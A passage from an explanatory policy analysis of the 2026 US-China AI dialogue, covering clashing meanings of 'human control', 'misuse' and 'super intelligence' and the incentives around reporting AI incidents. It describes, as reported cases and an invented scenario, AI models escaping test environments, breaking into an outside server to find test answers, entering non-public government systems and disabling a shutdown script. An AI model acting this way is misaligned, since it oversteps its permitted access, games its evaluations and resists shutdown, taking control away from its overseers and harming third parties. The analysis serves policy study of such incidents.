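Even where the two countries named the same danger, they could test for it differently. A Chinese state think tank checked whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, and classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The test in American policy was whether AI made a chemical weapon easier to build than an internet search would. A model that refused direct questions could pass the first test but still fail the second if it helped with a series of harmless-looking steps. If the governments exchanged results without explaining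 their methods, each could misread the other's findings.

Both studies are now out of date. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework five months after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents, and Xi's remarks on loss of control came two years later. For the American side, the study relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. A repeat of the study might find that official Chinese texts now discuss loss of control as much as American ones do. At Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

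### Human control

Human control is the easiest phrase for both governments to use. Xi used it in Washington and again in Shenzhen. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange ideas on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest use of the idea of human control because it reserves one specific decision, whether to use a nuclear weapon, for people. But it sets no limit on how much AI may contribute to the advice those people receive. A president with four minutes to decide and nothing but an AI's assessment to rely on would have only limited control over the decision.

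Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement is less clear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an order would break the first rule but probably not the second. China's public account doesn't clarify which rule was agreed, because Xi's sentence about human control isn't specific to military AI and would apply equally to a hospital chatbot.

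As long as the talks are about weapons or runaway agents, the governments also don't have to agree on whose control they mean, because each wants its own officials to be able to stop them. The difference between Party control and user control would come up if negotiators moved on to chatbots, because an American company could hardly accept a joint standard that required a "controllable" model to avoid criticising the Party.

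Translation adds a smaller problem. Xinhua reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for coordination against AI's "safety risks", while EconoTimes reported that he spoke of "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American who hears "safety" may expect talks about models that deceive their developers, while a Chinese official can use the same mandate to bring up foreign deepfakes.

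### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

Neither government wants a chatbot to help a terrorist with a pathogen. TC260 warns of extremists using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of weapons, and American senators have warned of terrorists doing the same. This risk is a convenient subject for diplomats because it comes from third parties rather than from either government.

Scholars have used this common ground too. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, which had already exchanged definitions of AI terms, worked in 2026 on the risk from non-state actors. In this unofficial dialogue, scholars and former officials can try out wording before a government has to commit to it. Brookings also hosted a discussion of the official talks in October, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

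But the two sides agree on less than the word "misuse" suggests. The senators' statement, which Wasil and Durgin quote, lists "foreign adversaries" before terrorists among those who might misuse AI, and many Americans would count China as a foreign adversary. Chinese security officials use "hostile forces" for exiled dissidents as well as foreign governments. Beijing would therefore see a dissident in California who uses AI to write pamphlets as a non-state actor misusing AI, while Washington would see the same person as an ordinary citizen.

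Negotiators could avoid the argument by listing harms instead of culprits. The list would include helping someone make nerve gas or shut down a hospital's computers. It would leave out political speech, so Beijing would have to pursue that complaint elsewhere. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 took roughly this approach when they focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### A slowdown and "super intelligence"

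Party media treat the American proposal to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. Trump rejects it too, because he wants to stay ahead. Neither president is asking for a slowdown, so the disagreement does little to hinder the talks at present.

The two governments could still agree on a narrower measure, such as requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release. In Caixin, Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A serious requirement would delay any model that failed to meet it, but officials in both countries could call it quality control. China already requires tests before a public launch, though mostly for dangers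 other than catastrophe or loss of control.

The term "super intelligence" causes more confusion. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Washington accordingly calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's news flash on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), also refers only to AI.

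Most researchers, including Zeng Yi, reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. The White House applies the term to the emerging technologies the dialogue covers, which would include systems already in use.

If the two governments promised to report "serious SI incidents", a faulty hospital chatbot might qualify in the White House's sense of the term, but there might be nothing to report in the researchers' sense, because arguably nobody has built such a system yet. A promise to keep superintelligence under human control would be routine in the first sense and the hardest in the field to keep in the second. Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, but they didn't discuss a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The "minimum guardrails" in that headline are also vague.

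### Why both sides would rather keep quiet

In a useful incident report, one government would tell the other what a model did, how it got past its safeguards and whether the danger is over, but each of these facts can also help a rival.

Political security gives Chinese officials a further reason for secrecy, beyond the usual ones. Minister of State Security Chen Yixin puts threats to the Party's safety first among AI's risks, and he treats leaks to foreigners as a danger in themselves. An official who tells the US government that a state-approved model went out of control gives it information it could use to embarrass the Party. If the model had also produced political content, the official might not be able to share its records at all.

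American policy gives Chinese officials a more practical reason for silence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If a Chinese model escaped while running in a rented data centre in Malaysia, reporting the incident honestly would mean disclosing where the model had been running, and American officials could use that information to cut off the company's supply of computing power.

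Washington also has information to protect. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. If an American model escaped by a new hacking method, a full report would reveal the method to Beijing, which Washington accuses of hacking.

According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. But the most useful detail, the flaw that let the model escape, is often sensitive.

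### A Chinese model breaks out

The channel's value depends on cases like the following, which is invented but close to incidents that TC260 described in its 2026 framework.

A company in Hangzhou is testing how well a new model finds software flaws. The model uses a flaw in the test environment to get onto the company's network, then breaks into a server in Virginia in search of the test answers. Engineers notice after six hours and cut it off, and nobody is hurt.

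The Americans who own the server see an intrusion from a Chinese address. They cannot know that a model did it by itself, and Chinese state hacking is the obvious explanation. Christopher LaRoche worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack in this way. A phone call from Beijing in the first hours could prevent that mistake if the Americans believed the caller.

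But it is unclear whether anyone in Beijing would make the call. The company would have to tell a regulator, which would then have to tell whoever runs the channel. EconoTimes found no public information on who runs it, what counts as reportable or what should happen after an alert. The first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, so the commerce ministry may have the contacts, while the Cyberspace Administration has the technical knowledge.

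The wording would then matter. These are guesses at how each side would describe the case, beside facts that the other could check:

| Question | Beijing | Washington | Checkable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A security incident during testing | A cyberattack by a Chinese model | A program entered a server without the owner's permission |
| Who is responsible? | The company | The company, and possibly the state | The company's name and the address it connected from |
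| Is it over? | The situation is under control | Unknown | The time of the last connection, and where engineers searched for copies |
| How did it get out? | A technical fault, now repaired | The first thing to find out | The flaw, in enough detail for others to repair it |

Beijing would have good reason to avoid the phrase "loss of control" (失控), even though the case fits the definition that Tsinghua's CISS published. The model departed from its engineers' goals and went unsupervised for six hours. Xi has promised AI that is always under human control, so an official who reported a loss of control would be reporting that China had fallen short of his demand. "Security incident" is a safer term and also fits the existing emergency guidelines.

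At least one state-linked outlet has discussed the problem openly. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account connected to the state broadcaster. Its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says the November talks need to decide which model behaviours count as "serious loss of control" (严重失控). It adds that the governments must settle which escapes to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. This agenda is more practical than anything in the two governments' public summaries, and the post shows that Chinese media can use the terms "loss of control" and "escape" (逃逸) when covering the talks.

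Whether officials report incidents would still depend a lot on their incentives. Suppose a Chinese official expects to lose 10 points from the embarrassment of reporting an incident, and 40 if he keeps it quiet and Washington discovers it. His expected loss from silence is 40 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so he has an incentive to report only if that chance is above 25%. He probably has an incentive to report the break-in in Virginia, because the server's owners will find it. He almost certainly has none to report a model that disabled its shutdown script inside the company's own building, though engineers in both countries could learn just as much from it.

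The governments could make reports more likely by reducing the harm from reporting. If Washington promised not to use the reports to enforce chip controls, and the harm fell from 10 points to 4, the official should report whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%. American officials face the same calculation, and would want a promise that China wouldn't use their reports for propaganda.

American models have caused similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. It is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing about this if the channel had existed. Bessent describes the channel as a way for each country to report serious incidents involving its own models,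 which could include this one, but the incident didn't affect China.

His description also assumes that a government knows what its country's models are doing. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, so British officials knew before Beijing could. When anyone can download a model, its developer may never hear of an escape. A better rule would put the duty on whichever government learns of the incident first.

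### Shared words and real agreement

Sceptics can argue that phrases such as "human control" make the talks look more successful than they are. For example, after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, both governments endorsed "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they define it differently. The trade boards announced at that summit left out most of the hardest questions, including AI and advanced chips.

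The two governments still disagree in public, even though they share some phrases. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles. That summer, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media had presented the coming talks as a sign that the United States feared China was gaining the upper hand. An audience that believes this will expect American concessions, which makes it harder for Beijing to offer any of its own.

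The case for vague wording is that the talks might not exist without it. If American officials had insisted in September on a definition of loss of control, Chinese negotiators would have needed approval from several ministries, and Xi's visit would have ended before they got it. A person close to the Chinese negotiators, quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, similarly said that time was very short and that the two sides had left specific questions for November. Vague wording also lets each leader claim at home that the other accepted his view.

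The vagueness did little harm in September, when the leaders were only agreeing to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. It will be much riskier once the channel is in use, because whoever answers a call has to know whether it is a warning, an excuse or a threat. Crisis communication between the two countries has already failed once over a political objection. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart because Beijing objected to the shootdown, even though the two sides were able to talk and shared an interest in avoiding war.

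In 1971, the Soviet Union and the United States got around such problems by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The agreement described an event, so they didn't have to agree about communism or which of them was the aggressor. An AI equivalent could start with two events: a model enters an outside computer without permission, or it keeps running after its operators have tried to stop it. A Marxist who thinks AI is only a tool and an American who expects superintelligence could both recognise either event.

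Detecting these incidents is harder than detecting a nuclear explosion, and a government could still stay silent. But a narrow list would at least make silence a clear breach of the agreement. Under the present wording, a government that kept quiet about the Virginia break-in could say it hadn't considered the incident serious.
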